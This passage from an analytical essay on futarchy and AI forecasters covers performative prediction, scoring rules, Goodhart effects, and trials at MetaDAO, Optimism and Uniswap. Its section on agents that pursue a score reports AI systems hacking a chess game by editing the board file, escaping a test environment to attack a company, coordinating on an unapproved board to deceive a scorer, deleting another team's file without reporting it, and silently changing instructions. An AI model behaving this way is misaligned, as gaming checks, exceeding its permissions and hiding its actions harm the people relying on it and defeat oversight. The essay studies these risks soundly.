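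*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a model in which proper scoring rules encourage experts to manipulate events through their predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest treatment. It shows that for every strictly proper scoring rule, including the quadratic score, there are cases where only one forecast is honest but a different one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

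Their example of a bank run has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would both come true and would both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so the score gives an honest forecaster no reason to prefer the lower one, which would probably spare the bank. A forecaster willing to misreport could reduce its expected error to 0.054 by declaring a run certain, which would make the true chance of a run about 95 per cent.

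Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial solution for questions with two possible answers. If the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts can affect the event, some scoring rule will make the best report as close to honest as the designer likes. But such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In their example, an expert is paid millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained this way might learn very little about events with probabilities near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee reports that are arbitrarily close to honest.

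### How strongly people respond

The size of the problem depends on the slope of f, which measures how far the true chance moves when the forecast does. If the slope in the hospital example were 0.2 instead of 0.7, with the same fixed point, the best report would be 0.72 and the true chance 0.68, so the forecaster would still exaggerate, but only by about four percentage points.

Public betting prices can affect events in the same way. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a price can coordinate people because everyone sees the same number and knows that others see it too. A donor may privately think a candidate is finished but keep giving until a public price suggests that other donors agree. After Joe Biden's debate in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw reportedly rose from about 19 to roughly 50 per cent by the next day. Party officials and donors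 could then react to the odds as well as the debate. Nechepurenko doesn't argue that the market caused their panic, and describes the evidence on the effects of public forecasts as mixed. Donors, officials and journalists respond to public forecasts much more than ordinary voters do.

Nechepurenko expects a price to influence people most when it moves permanently, trading is mostly in one direction, and many traders are behind the move. Donald Trump's price rose by about 11 points after the debate and again after the attempt on his life in July. Four hours later, the first rise had shrunk to two points, but the second remained. An index combining the three conditions is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the shooting. The index describes only the trading, not how people responded to it, and it relies on a guess about how concentrated the traders' positions were. To know whether prices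 change events, researchers would have to estimate the slope itself.

Futarchy would probably make the slope steeper. Hanson's rule is triggered by price gaps that last for weeks, not by brief movements, and Nechepurenko expects people to organise around these lasting gaps. If the Riverside plan stays well ahead, builders may start hiring and shops may sign leases nearby, and the plan will then do better than it would have without the high price. This effect depends little on accuracy, and in the 2024 election the most visible platform made the least accurate forecasts.

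### Paying forecasters to beat each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* removes the reward for influencing events by giving each forecaster its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores. Suppose two AIs forecast whether the radiologists will keep using the reader, and the radiologists respond to the average of the two forecasts. If both report 1, each has an expected error of 0.10, and they tie. If one reports 0.67 instead, the average falls to 0.83 and the true chance to 0.78. That forecaster's expected error rises to 0.18, but its rival's rises to 0.22, so it wins by about 0.03. In this example, 0.67 is the best report whatever the rival does, so two forecasters that want to win will both be honest.

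The paper's main theorem covers forecasters who could mislead a board about which option to choose. Suppose the forecaster that gained by reporting 5 per cent for an option with a 50 per cent chance now has an honest rival. If the board judges each option by the more favourable of the two forecasts, it still picks the better option, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.20 less than its rival.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one knows more than the others about an option, it has a reason to get that option chosen, because its extra knowledge will help it there. The proof also assumes that the forecasters settle into an equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its own report, and that the board keeps to its decision rule. A board given forecasts of 50 per cent and 5 per cent may find it hard to commit to believing the higher one. If it averages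 the forecasts instead, the basic result still holds for two forecasters, but for larger groups it requires that they be able to coordinate their reports.

Copies of one model create a different problem. If both always give the same answer, each scores zero whether the answer is true or false, so the contest gives them no reason to be honest. In the paper's toy environment, training on the contest removed already-learned manipulation faster and more thoroughly than training that only stopped rewarding it.

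### Forecasts for someone who has to act

Futarchy already uses one remedy by asking for a separate forecast for each option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) explains the value of this with a simplified epidemic. Officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50 per cent, and distancing always works. A high forecast prevents the cases and a low one lets them happen, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whichever the officials choose. A forecaster can therefore give a useful warning without looking wrong when people act on it.

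This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the choice of option. At the hospital, an estimate of 0.62 with the scan reader could still encourage or discourage the radiologists after the purchase. The board could include their training in the definition of the option, or withhold the estimate from the radiologists until the year is over. A market with public prices can't keep its estimates private, but a single AI forecaster can report to the board alone. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scores still don't guarantee honesty here, because the forecaster may gain by steering the choice.

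Another remedy is to score forecasts that nobody reads until the outcome is known. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI forecasters took a similar approach, having them predict "counterfactual worlds" that their answers couldn't influence. Suppose the chance that the radiologists keep using the reader is 50 per cent if they see no forecast. A forecaster scored only on sealed answers does best by reporting 50 per cent. If the hospital then publishes that answer, the true chance rises to 55 per cent, so the forecast is honest but five points too low. This is no drawback for an epidemic warning, because officials want to know what will happen if nobody responds.

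Developers can also train the forecaster without rewarding it for its effects on the world. Each round of training takes the last result as given and moves the forecast towards it. In the hospital example, a forecast of 1 leads to a true chance of 0.9, so the next forecast is 0.9. Later forecasts are 0.83 and 0.78, and they approach a fixed point of 0.67, where the forecast matches the true chance. The forecaster becomes honest without being rewarded for making the event predictable. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a market in which each trader has little influence also ends up close to a fixed point, though a large group of identical AI traders may not behave like many small ones.

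Honest forecasts can still do damage. In the bank example, this kind of training moves the forecast to 90 per cent if it starts above 60, and to 10 per cent if it starts below. The forecaster has no preference between the two, but what happens to the bank depends on where the forecast started. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that a preference for predictable outcomes could return, for instance if a model learns to search for high-scoring answers or customers keep only the forecasters with the best records. A hospital that renewed its contract with whichever AI had the lowest error would keep the one that always reported 1.

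An overseer has to read forecasts to use them, so they can't all be sealed. A group of 40 hospitals that already chooses at random whether to buy at four of them could seal the forecasts for those four. The forecaster would make all its forecasts before the four were drawn and receive a score only for the sealed ones, so it would gain nothing by influencing the boards or the radiologists. The other 36 boards would read separate estimates for buying and not buying, and not show them to the staff. The group would learn about the forecaster's accuracy slowly, from four hospitals at a time. A board facing a single large decision couldn't use this method and would have to rely on how developers had trained the forecaster.

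## Whether the chosen measure survives being optimised

Even an honest, unmanipulated forecaster predicts only the number it is asked about. Suppose the hospital's auditors learn about missed diagnoses mainly from follow-up scans, and a manager proposes stopping most of those scans. The auditors would count fewer missed diagnoses and waiting times would fall, so the measure would rise from 0.58 to 0.63, but more patients would go home with undetected tumours. A good forecaster would report 0.63, and the board's rule would approve the proposal, whereas a mediocre one might overlook the effect on the auditors' count and predict little change.

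Metric gaming means raising a number without raising what people wanted it to capture. Some measures survive a good deal of optimisation and others fail quickly, depending on the kind of errors they have. The usual warning about metric gaming is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is often worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is too strong as a general statement.

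### The best-looking of a hundred policies

Suppose a policy's effect on measured welfare is its effect on true welfare plus an error, and that the true effect and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The error includes only the mismatch that forecasters can foresee, like the missing follow-up scans. Random slips in the auditors' counting matter much less, because nobody can predict which policy they will make look better.

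Measured effects then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the policy that looks best has an expected measured gain of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of such a gain that is real:

variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of errors).

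With equal variances, half of the measured gain of 3.5 is real, or about 1.8. The auditors will later confirm the full 3.5, and the forecaster will get an excellent score.

Researchers call this regressional Goodhart, one of four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests it is the easiest kind to correct, because a statistician can discount each estimate for its likely error. The discount can change which policy ranks first. A measured gain of 3 in a field where errors have variance 3 is worth 0.75 on average, while a measured gain of 2 where errors have variance 0.25 is worth 1.6. Futarchy's rule would choose the first policy because its measured gain is larger.

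Hanson's rule also passes every policy that clearly beats the status quo, not just the best of a hundred. If any measured gain were enough, a quarter of the policies that passed would lower true welfare. Requiring a clear gain reduces that share.

So far, better forecasts still help. A forecaster that adds its own random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, would pick a policy with a real gain of about 1.4 instead of 1.8. This changes when the policies that inflate the measure most do so at the expense of the real thing. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the formula to true effects and errors that are related. The real share becomes

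(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of true effects, b the variance of errors and c their covariance, which is negative when large errors tend to accompany real losses. They prove it for cases where true effects vary more than errors, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair of bell curves. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25.

| Errors and true effects | Forecaster | Measured gain | Real gain |
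|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Imperfect | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Unrelated | Perfect | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Opposed | Imperfect | 2.9 | −0.7 |
| Opposed | Perfect | 3.5 | −0.9 |

When the measure's errors and the true effects are opposed, a better forecaster does more harm. The measured gains are the same whether or not they are opposed, so the board cannot tell which case it is in from the measure or the forecaster's record.

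### Rare large errors and deliberate ones

If an accounting fluke adds 10 standard deviations to the measured score of one of the hundred policies, that policy will almost certainly be chosen, with a measured gain of about 10 standard deviations and, on average, no real gain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If these errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than it does, the true value of the selected policies falls back towards the average as selection gets stricter. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, true value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless and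 strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which large errors go with low true value and pushing the measure up drives true value to its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result. Hanson's welfare measure is bounded between 0 and 1, but if most policies change it by 0.01 or 0.02, a fluke of 0.2 is still 10 to 20 times the usual effect. Limiting how much any one component can add to the measure would give better protection.

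A measure can also fail for reasons other than chance. In extremal Goodhart, a policy pushes the measure far beyond the range where it was observed to track the goal. Shorter hospital appointments may mean better-run clinics up to a point, but that pattern may not hold for two-minute appointments. In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Healthy people join gyms, so a health index might include gym memberships, but a government that hands out free memberships will raise the index more than it improves health.

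The fourth kind, adversarial Goodhart, requires someone trying to exploit the measure. Hanson's plan to pay proposers a share of a policy's estimated value gives them a reason to try, because they are paid even if the whole gain is an error. A proposer who searched a hundred policies for the largest error, ignoring their true effects, would find an overestimate of about 2.5 standard deviations, with no real gain on average. Finding such an error may be much easier than finding a policy that makes a nation better off.

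AI makes such searches easy. If errors stayed unrelated to true effects, drafting 10,000 policies instead of 100 would raise the top-scoring policy's expected measured gain from 3.5 to 5.4 and its expected real gain from 1.8 to 2.7. The extra searching would then be worthwhile, but the assumption fails when proposers look for loopholes.

### Hanson's protections

Hanson expects people to tamper with the welfare measure because so much depends on it. A company that rewards its sales staff for happy customers, he writes, shouldn't let them run the customer survey. But a great deal already depends on GDP, and most rich countries keep corruption of that figure within tolerable limits. He proposes having several agencies measure welfare separately and using the median of their results. If each of five agencies had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, three or more would be corrupt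 less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone who wanted to sway a decision would also have to distort the measurement under only one of the options, as with sabotage.

Taking the median of several agencies' measurements protects against bribery but not against a badly defined measure. Hanson's example is the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of nails it produced and made a few enormous ones. Five honest agencies would have measured that weight accurately, and the factory would still have been rewarded.

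He would also bar markets from approving policies that substantially change how agencies measure welfare, because traders would support a policy that raised the estimate of welfare without raising welfare itself. The same caution applies to policies that change the political process that defines welfare. If two nations signed a treaty to count each other's welfare, elected representatives would have to approve that part, while markets judged the rest.

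This ban would easily stop a bill that put the statistics office under the president's staff. Stopping follow-up scans is harder to classify, because it is an ordinary clinical decision that also changes what the auditors see. Hanson's final wording covers policies that "substantially and systematically" influence the measurement. A judge applying this wording would need to understand the auditors' sources about as well as the proposer does.

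Courts would strike down a measure if representatives wrote a favoured policy into it, such as a bonus for building a particular road, much as they stop tax laws from singling out one person. In Hanson's final design, a definition of the measure is invalid if it too directly implements a specific policy that is justified by its effect on other measurable outcomes. A careful drafter might get round this rule by rewarding a general quantity, such as new road per resident, that only one planned project would raise much.

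Hanson accepts that his system would amplify errors in the measure. He replies that businesses face the same difficulty when they pay chief executives, plant managers and salespeople by results, and that they often cope with it. But a manager who catches a salesman booking fake orders can refuse to pay him, whereas under futarchy only the veto or one of the bans can stop a proposal that passes the market test.

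He adds that any government that learns from crude welfare measures risks responding to their errors. This is true, but the risk grows with the number of plans considered. In the equal-variance example, a minister who picks the best-looking of three plans gets an average error of about 0.6 standard deviations, while a market that screens 10,000 plans gets 2.7.

### Values that are hard to measure

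Schools that pay teachers by test scores may get less of everything the tests don't cover. Economists therefore sometimes recommend a flat salary over paying for whatever is easy to measure. Futarchy might neglect beauty or friendliness in the same way.

Hanson replies that the comparison with teachers fails. Teachers dislike having their pay depend on noisy measures, because they are averse to risk and their effort is hidden. Traders are roughly neutral about risk, and their forecasts involve no relevant hidden effort. The welfare measure can therefore include every important value, even if the best available indicator of that value is noisy. For example, many independent commissions could rank city centres around the world for beauty and comfort, and each city's welfare measure could include its median ranking.

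This reply is right about traders. If a commission's score is sometimes ten points too high and sometimes ten too low, the expected score is unchanged, and traders can still estimate a policy's effect on it. More indicators also help when their errors are independent. Averaging four equally good indicators would give the highest-scoring of the hundred policies a measured gain of 2.8 and a real gain of 2.2, compared with 3.5 and 1.8 for a single indicator.

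Hanson's reply doesn't cover the people who propose policies or carry them out, and they do exert hidden effort. A proposer who learns that the commissioners visit only the main square can draft a plan that cleans up the square and neglects the rest of the city. Once the plan passes, the city's street managers can likewise concentrate their staff on the square. Traders who foresee this have no reason to object, because their bets pay on the commission's ranking. The error in the ranking is then no longer random and always favours the square.

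Including noisy measures is still better than leaving them out. If the measure includes both test scores and a survey of how well pupils reason, traders will mark down a policy that makes teachers drill for the test. But the indicators need to be hard to influence as well as right on average. For example, commissions could wait until the policy has taken effect and then randomly choose which streets to inspect.

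Survival is harder to add to the measure. Nobody can collect on a bet if a disaster kills everyone who might pay, so prices reflect only the futures in which people survive. Suppose a policy would bring welfare of 0.70 if people survive but has a 10 per cent chance of ending in such a disaster, while the status quo offers a safe 0.65. Traders would estimate 0.70 for the policy, but its expected value is 0.63 if the disaster counts as zero. Hanson suggests that agencies estimate afterwards how great the danger had been and include this in measured welfare. Traders would then have to consider the risk, but the welfare figure would depend on the agencies' judgement about a disaster that didn't happen.

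### Betting that voters will fix the flaw

Hanson's main protection against an unforeseen flaw in the welfare measure is the second market's veto. Traders in this market estimate how a proposal would affect welfare as the law will define it after some delay, such as a year. If they clearly expect it to lower welfare under that later definition, the proposal fails even if it passes under today's. The decision doesn't have to wait a year, because traders bet now on a number that agencies will calculate from next year's definition. Anyone who spots a flaw can therefore bet that representatives will recognise and correct it by then.

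Suppose a country's measure counts crimes reported to the police. A proposal would require victims to report crimes in person at one central station. Reports would fall, and traders estimate welfare at 0.63 with the policy and 0.60 without it. If representatives replace police reports with a survey of victims during the year, the policy will score only 0.55, because the police will be solving fewer crimes. The status quo will still score 0.60. Let p be the chance that representatives make the change if the policy passes. The veto market's estimate for the policy is

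0.55p + 0.63(1 − p) = 0.63 − 0.08p.

If a gap has to be at least 0.02 to count as clear, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a new definition | With the policy | Without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.606 | 0.60 | No veto |
| 50% | 0.590 | 0.60 | No veto, because the gap is too small |
| 70% | 0.574 | 0.60 | Veto |

The veto works only if the chance of a correction is at least 63 per cent. In the middle row, traders expect the policy to do harm under next year's definition, but it passes anyway because the gap between their estimates is too small to trigger a veto. Requiring a clear gap protects the country from doubtful new policies, but here it lets one through. Requiring a smaller gap for vetoes than for approvals would fix this, but would also block some good proposals.

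The bets also reward traders who find a flaw in a policy only if the policy passes despite it. A trader who thinks the chance of correction is 70 per cent can sell 1,000 units of the policy at $0.63 in the veto market and expect to gain $56 if it passes. If her trades help to veto it, they are void and she earns nothing. Futarchy could pay her from its subsidies instead, for example through a bounty if representatives later correct the flaw she identified.

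Even with good incentives, the traders only predict what voters and their representatives will do, so the veto depends on voters noticing the flaw. In the crime example, fewer reports look like good news unless someone runs a separate survey. A policy that distorts the official figures may also weaken the evidence people would need to discover the distortion.

The people who set the measure must also notice a flaw within the year. A hospital that stops follow-up scans may not see the extra deaths for five years. Even if everyone expects the board to change its measure in the fourth year, stopping the scans will still score well under next year's definition. A longer delay would catch more of these flaws.

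It would also give a policy more time to influence the people who judge it. A government might subsidise news outlets that praise its crime figures, or a company's AI assistant might persuade hospital staff that follow-up scans are wasteful. Traders who foresee this will expect the definition to stay as it is, so the veto market will support the policy. Hanson bars policies that substantially influence how welfare is defined, but a court would struggle to apply this rule to a policy that changes public opinion as a side effect.

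Representatives also gain power from the veto. Hanson concedes that people with private information about upcoming changes to the definition might have more influence, but considers this an acceptable tradeoff. A majority could also defeat a policy now by announcing that it will penalise that policy next year, which would bring back ordinary legislation to a small extent.

Hanson considers including later definitions of welfare in the main measure. Total welfare could be average welfare over the next twenty years, plus some weight on welfare as officials will define it at the end of that period. Later voters could then correct today's mistakes, but traders would also favour any policy that led those voters to adopt a more generous definition.

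### AI agents that pursue a score

Gao and colleagues tested the effects of optimising an imperfect measure by studying reward models. AI developers train these models to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use them to score a language model's answers. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then selected or trained a language model to score well with a smaller one.

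The true score, given by the large model, first rose and then fell. When the language model wrote n answers and the smaller reward model picked the best, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks when d is α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value when d is α ÷ β. If α were 1 and β 0.25, the true score would peak when selecting the best of about 150 answers, and the gain would disappear at around 24 million. Choosing among a few dozen human proposals is fairly mild optimisation, but having an AI draft and test millions of them is much stronger optimisation.

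Regressional Goodhart alone can't produce this fall, because it would only make the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models and more data raised the true score. They thought their GPT-3-series language models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, but expected that later systems might be capable of it.

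In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs, once by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

The same behaviour has appeared outside such contrived games. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

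Rates of cheating vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but that can't explain a difference of more than 60 percentage points.

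The low rates show that developers can build capable agents that seldom cheat on such tasks, but not that these agents are faithful in every respect. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, yet it silently changed instructions more often than any other model in AlShikh's business tasks. A cheating rate is itself a measure that developers will want to improve, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

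Bans on AI cheating have had mixed success, and Hanson's bans on gaming the welfare measure might too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

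Britain's AI Security Institute didn't prompt any model to cheat in its evaluations. It treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds, since its automated monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* also reports the institute's warning that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect. Courts and auditors policing a welfare measure would have the same difficulty detecting cheating in proposals drafted by such models.

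Exposing a loophole can also spread it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's submission, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no record to copy from, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

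A futarchy publishes its proposals and their prices. If AI agents write many of the proposals, they will probably reuse any loophole that gets one approved, and other agents may copy a loophole even from a vetoed proposal. Representatives would have to correct the definition of the measure quickly, not just reject the proposal that revealed the flaw.

### Systems that only forecast

These experiments concern agents that act to raise a score. They show what is likely to happen if an organisation tells such an agent to improve its welfare measure, or lets the agent propose policies and rewards it for those that pass. They are much weaker evidence about a forecaster that answers questions about other people's proposals, because it is scored on accuracy and gains nothing from a higher welfare figure unless its reward is tied to that figure.

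Cheating would also take a different form. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test using information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. A forecaster tested on past events could do this by looking up what happened. When it forecasts the results of real decisions, the outcome doesn't exist yet, and the board wants it to find more information. It could then cheat mainly by steering the board's choice or causing what it predicts.

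Keeping AI out of the proposer's role removes some of the danger, but a forecaster can't make a bad measure safe. In the follow-up scan example, the forecaster does nothing wrong by reporting 0.63, which is accurate, but the board makes a bad decision by applying its rule to that number. The manager may not have intended to game the measure, since fewer scans also save money.

The board can get more from the forecaster by asking more questions. It could ask for a separate forecast of each component of the measure, which would show that nearly all the expected gain comes from fewer recorded missed diagnoses. It could ask how many tumours an independent team would find if it rescanned a random sample of patients, and commission that team for some of the proposals it adopts. It could also borrow Hanson's veto and ask how likely the board is to change its measure within a year if it approves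 the proposal. If the forecaster thinks a change is likely, the board would have reason to look for the flaw before it votes. The hospital can score all of these answers for the proposals it adopts.

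## Whether the forecasts are accurate enough and can be checked

The hospital board has forecasts of 0.62 with the AI scan reader and 0.58 without it. If both are too high by 0.10, the board still makes the right choice, because the error cancels out of the gap. If only the first is too high by 0.10, the board buys a machine that makes care worse. The decision depends on the error in the gap. If each forecast has a typical error of σ, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the gap is

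σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

Suppose σ is 0.10 and the errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between the two errors | Typical error in the gap | Chance that a forecast gap of 0.04 favours the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 0.045 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.2% |

The board can learn σ from experience, since every option it adopts eventually produces a result. But it can't learn ρ this way, because it never sees the errors for both options in a decision. Two forecasters could have identical records even though one picks the wrong option 39 per cent of the time and the other almost never does. Telling them apart requires a comparison group or some way of scoring the options the market rejected, and most trials of futarchy have had neither.

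### Iowa and MetaDAO

The 1996 Iowa markets produced conditional forecasts, but nobody had to act on them. The Republicans nominated Bob Dole despite his weak prices, and he lost. His loss fits the forecast, but nobody could check the useful part, that another Republican would have done better, because this was a single decision with no comparison group.

MetaDAO has a much longer record. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counts 62 decisions across nine organisations, including MetaDAO itself, from MetaDAO's launch in November 2023 to early 2025. After a new version of the platform started in May 2024, people made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million, or about 246 trades and $54,000 per decision. One organisation, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants over four decisions, though Galaxy warns that some may have been hoping for free tokens. Participation was low in most of the others, partly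 because they still held ordinary votes alongside the markets.

Trading then grew quickly. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, the volume in proposal markets rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, and the number of projects that had launched on the platform as futarchies rose from two to eight. But Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reports that the platform's income fell by almost 80 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, to $556,000, although by the middle of the year a rival called Umia was preparing to bring much the same model to other blockchains.

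These figures show that people will trade in decision markets and trust them with money, but not that the decisions were good. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, argues that the right decision for some blockchain organisations may be the one that maximises the token's price, which MetaDAO's traders try to predict. But the price moves too much for anyone to tell afterwards whether they were right. In October 2025 the markets approved a sale of up to two million META tokens, which raised $10 million. That same quarter, META rose more than fivefold on news of a new trading system, while the crypto market lost a quarter of its value. By mid-2026 META was about 56 per cent below its October high. Swings that large would hide the 5 per cent gain that MetaDAO's early rule required. MetaDAO also has no comparison group, and nobody can observe what the token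 would have been worth if a rejected proposal had passed.

Butter, a company that runs what it calls conditional funding markets, has traders predict a specific measure instead of token prices. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024), a set of slides from the company, gives two reasons for avoiding token prices: too many other things affect them, and traders may end up guessing what other traders will pay. The slides list validation and controlled trials among the open questions.

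### The Optimism grant contest

The most informative trial was run in spring 2025 by Optimism, a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum. Optimism wanted to increase total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of the crypto that people have deposited in a project, across a group of related blockchains called the Superchain. Traders in Butter's markets and Optimism's existing Grants Council each picked five projects from the same list of 22. The grant was 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens per project. Traders estimated how much each project's TVL would rise over the 84 days ending on 12 June if it received a grant.

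Forecasters traded with play money, which Optimism handed out partly according to their past involvement in its governance. It offered real tokens as prizes to the most successful. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, excluding 4,122 suspected bots that made up about nine in ten sign-ups.

The traders' five projects gained about $32.5 million more TVL than the Council's top five. Nearly all of that difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point short of fifth. The two lists shared two projects, and two lists drawn at random would share at least that many 31 per cent of the time. The traders picked the two best performers and also the worst, while the Council's choices were closer to the middle. Optimism concludes that the markets did at least as well as the Council. That is a fair reading,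 but the lists differed by only three projects each, which is too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

The forecasts were poor. Traders expected the five winners to gain about $239 million in total. According to a reader who commented on the findings, they gained about $31 million. The traders' top choice, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million, but its measured TVL stayed at zero. Rocket Pool issues a token that people can deposit in other projects, and the contest's definition didn't count those deposits as Rocket Pool's own TVL. Many traders seem to have missed this, as did the Council, which ranked Rocket Pool second.

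Optimism suggests that play money encouraged inflated forecasts because forecasters had nothing to lose, that the markets' starting level may have anchored the estimates, and that some people may have traded to get their favourites into the top five. The prizes may have made this worse, because three-quarters of a forecaster's ranking depended on percentage profit (Optimism, *Announcing Forecaster Rewards*, 2025), which favours winning a long shot over making many small corrections. The organisers also had to recalculate the rankings because their program had read a profit of 790 per cent as 7.9.

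Hanson wrote in his original paper that play-money markets with a handful of traders typically succeed at gathering information. The Optimism contest is a counterexample if success means accurate numbers, but the markets held up on his usual test, which compares them with rival institutions. An error shared by every project doesn't change the ranking. But a rule that funds projects only when their forecast gain exceeds a fixed amount would have approved a great many bad ones.

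Even the comparison with the Council is disputed. A commenter who took part in the Council's selection said that members normally examine detailed plans but this time received little more than a list of names. The commenter thought random selection would have been a better control. A reply on Optimism's behalf said the Council had been free to run its usual process and had been advised to do so.

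The contest also ranked projects by their expected growth with a grant, when it should have ranked them by how much growth the grant would add. A project expected to grow by $50 million with or without the grant would beat one expected to grow by $40 million with it and not at all without it. To find out whether the grants had any effect, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the traders' cutoff. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, so chance more or less decided which of them won. Projects with grants appeared to grow faster, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth.

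That analysis treats the 17 projects outside the traders' top five as having no grant. But according to Optimism's list, the projects that the traders ranked sixth, seventh and eighth all won equal grants from the Council, so near the cutoff the analysts were largely comparing funded projects with other funded projects. Five projects that the traders rejected received 100,000 OP anyway, only because the Council was choosing from the same list. The traders' forecasts for those five can therefore be scored, at least roughly, if the two sets of grants arrived at about the same time.

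### Real money, and research projects

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports another blockchain project, repeated the experiment with real money in July 2025. Geer (2025) reports in *Case Study* that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 over five days to decide which of four lending services should get a $100,000 grant. This time they made separate forecasts for each service with and without the grant, which went to the service with the largest difference. The winner, Morpho, averaged a TVL of $207 million over 30 days, 11.8 per cent more than expected.

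The real-money forecast was much closer than Optimism's. The organisers could score four of the eight forecasts: Morpho's with the grant and the other three services' without it. The choice depended on the difference between each service's forecasts with and without the grant, and the organisers couldn't score any of those differences. An error of 11.8 per cent is about $22 million, more than 200 times the grant, so a good forecast of Morpho's total is little evidence of whether the money helped. There was no comparison group, and Geer adds that insiders had more influence than the foundation had anticipated.

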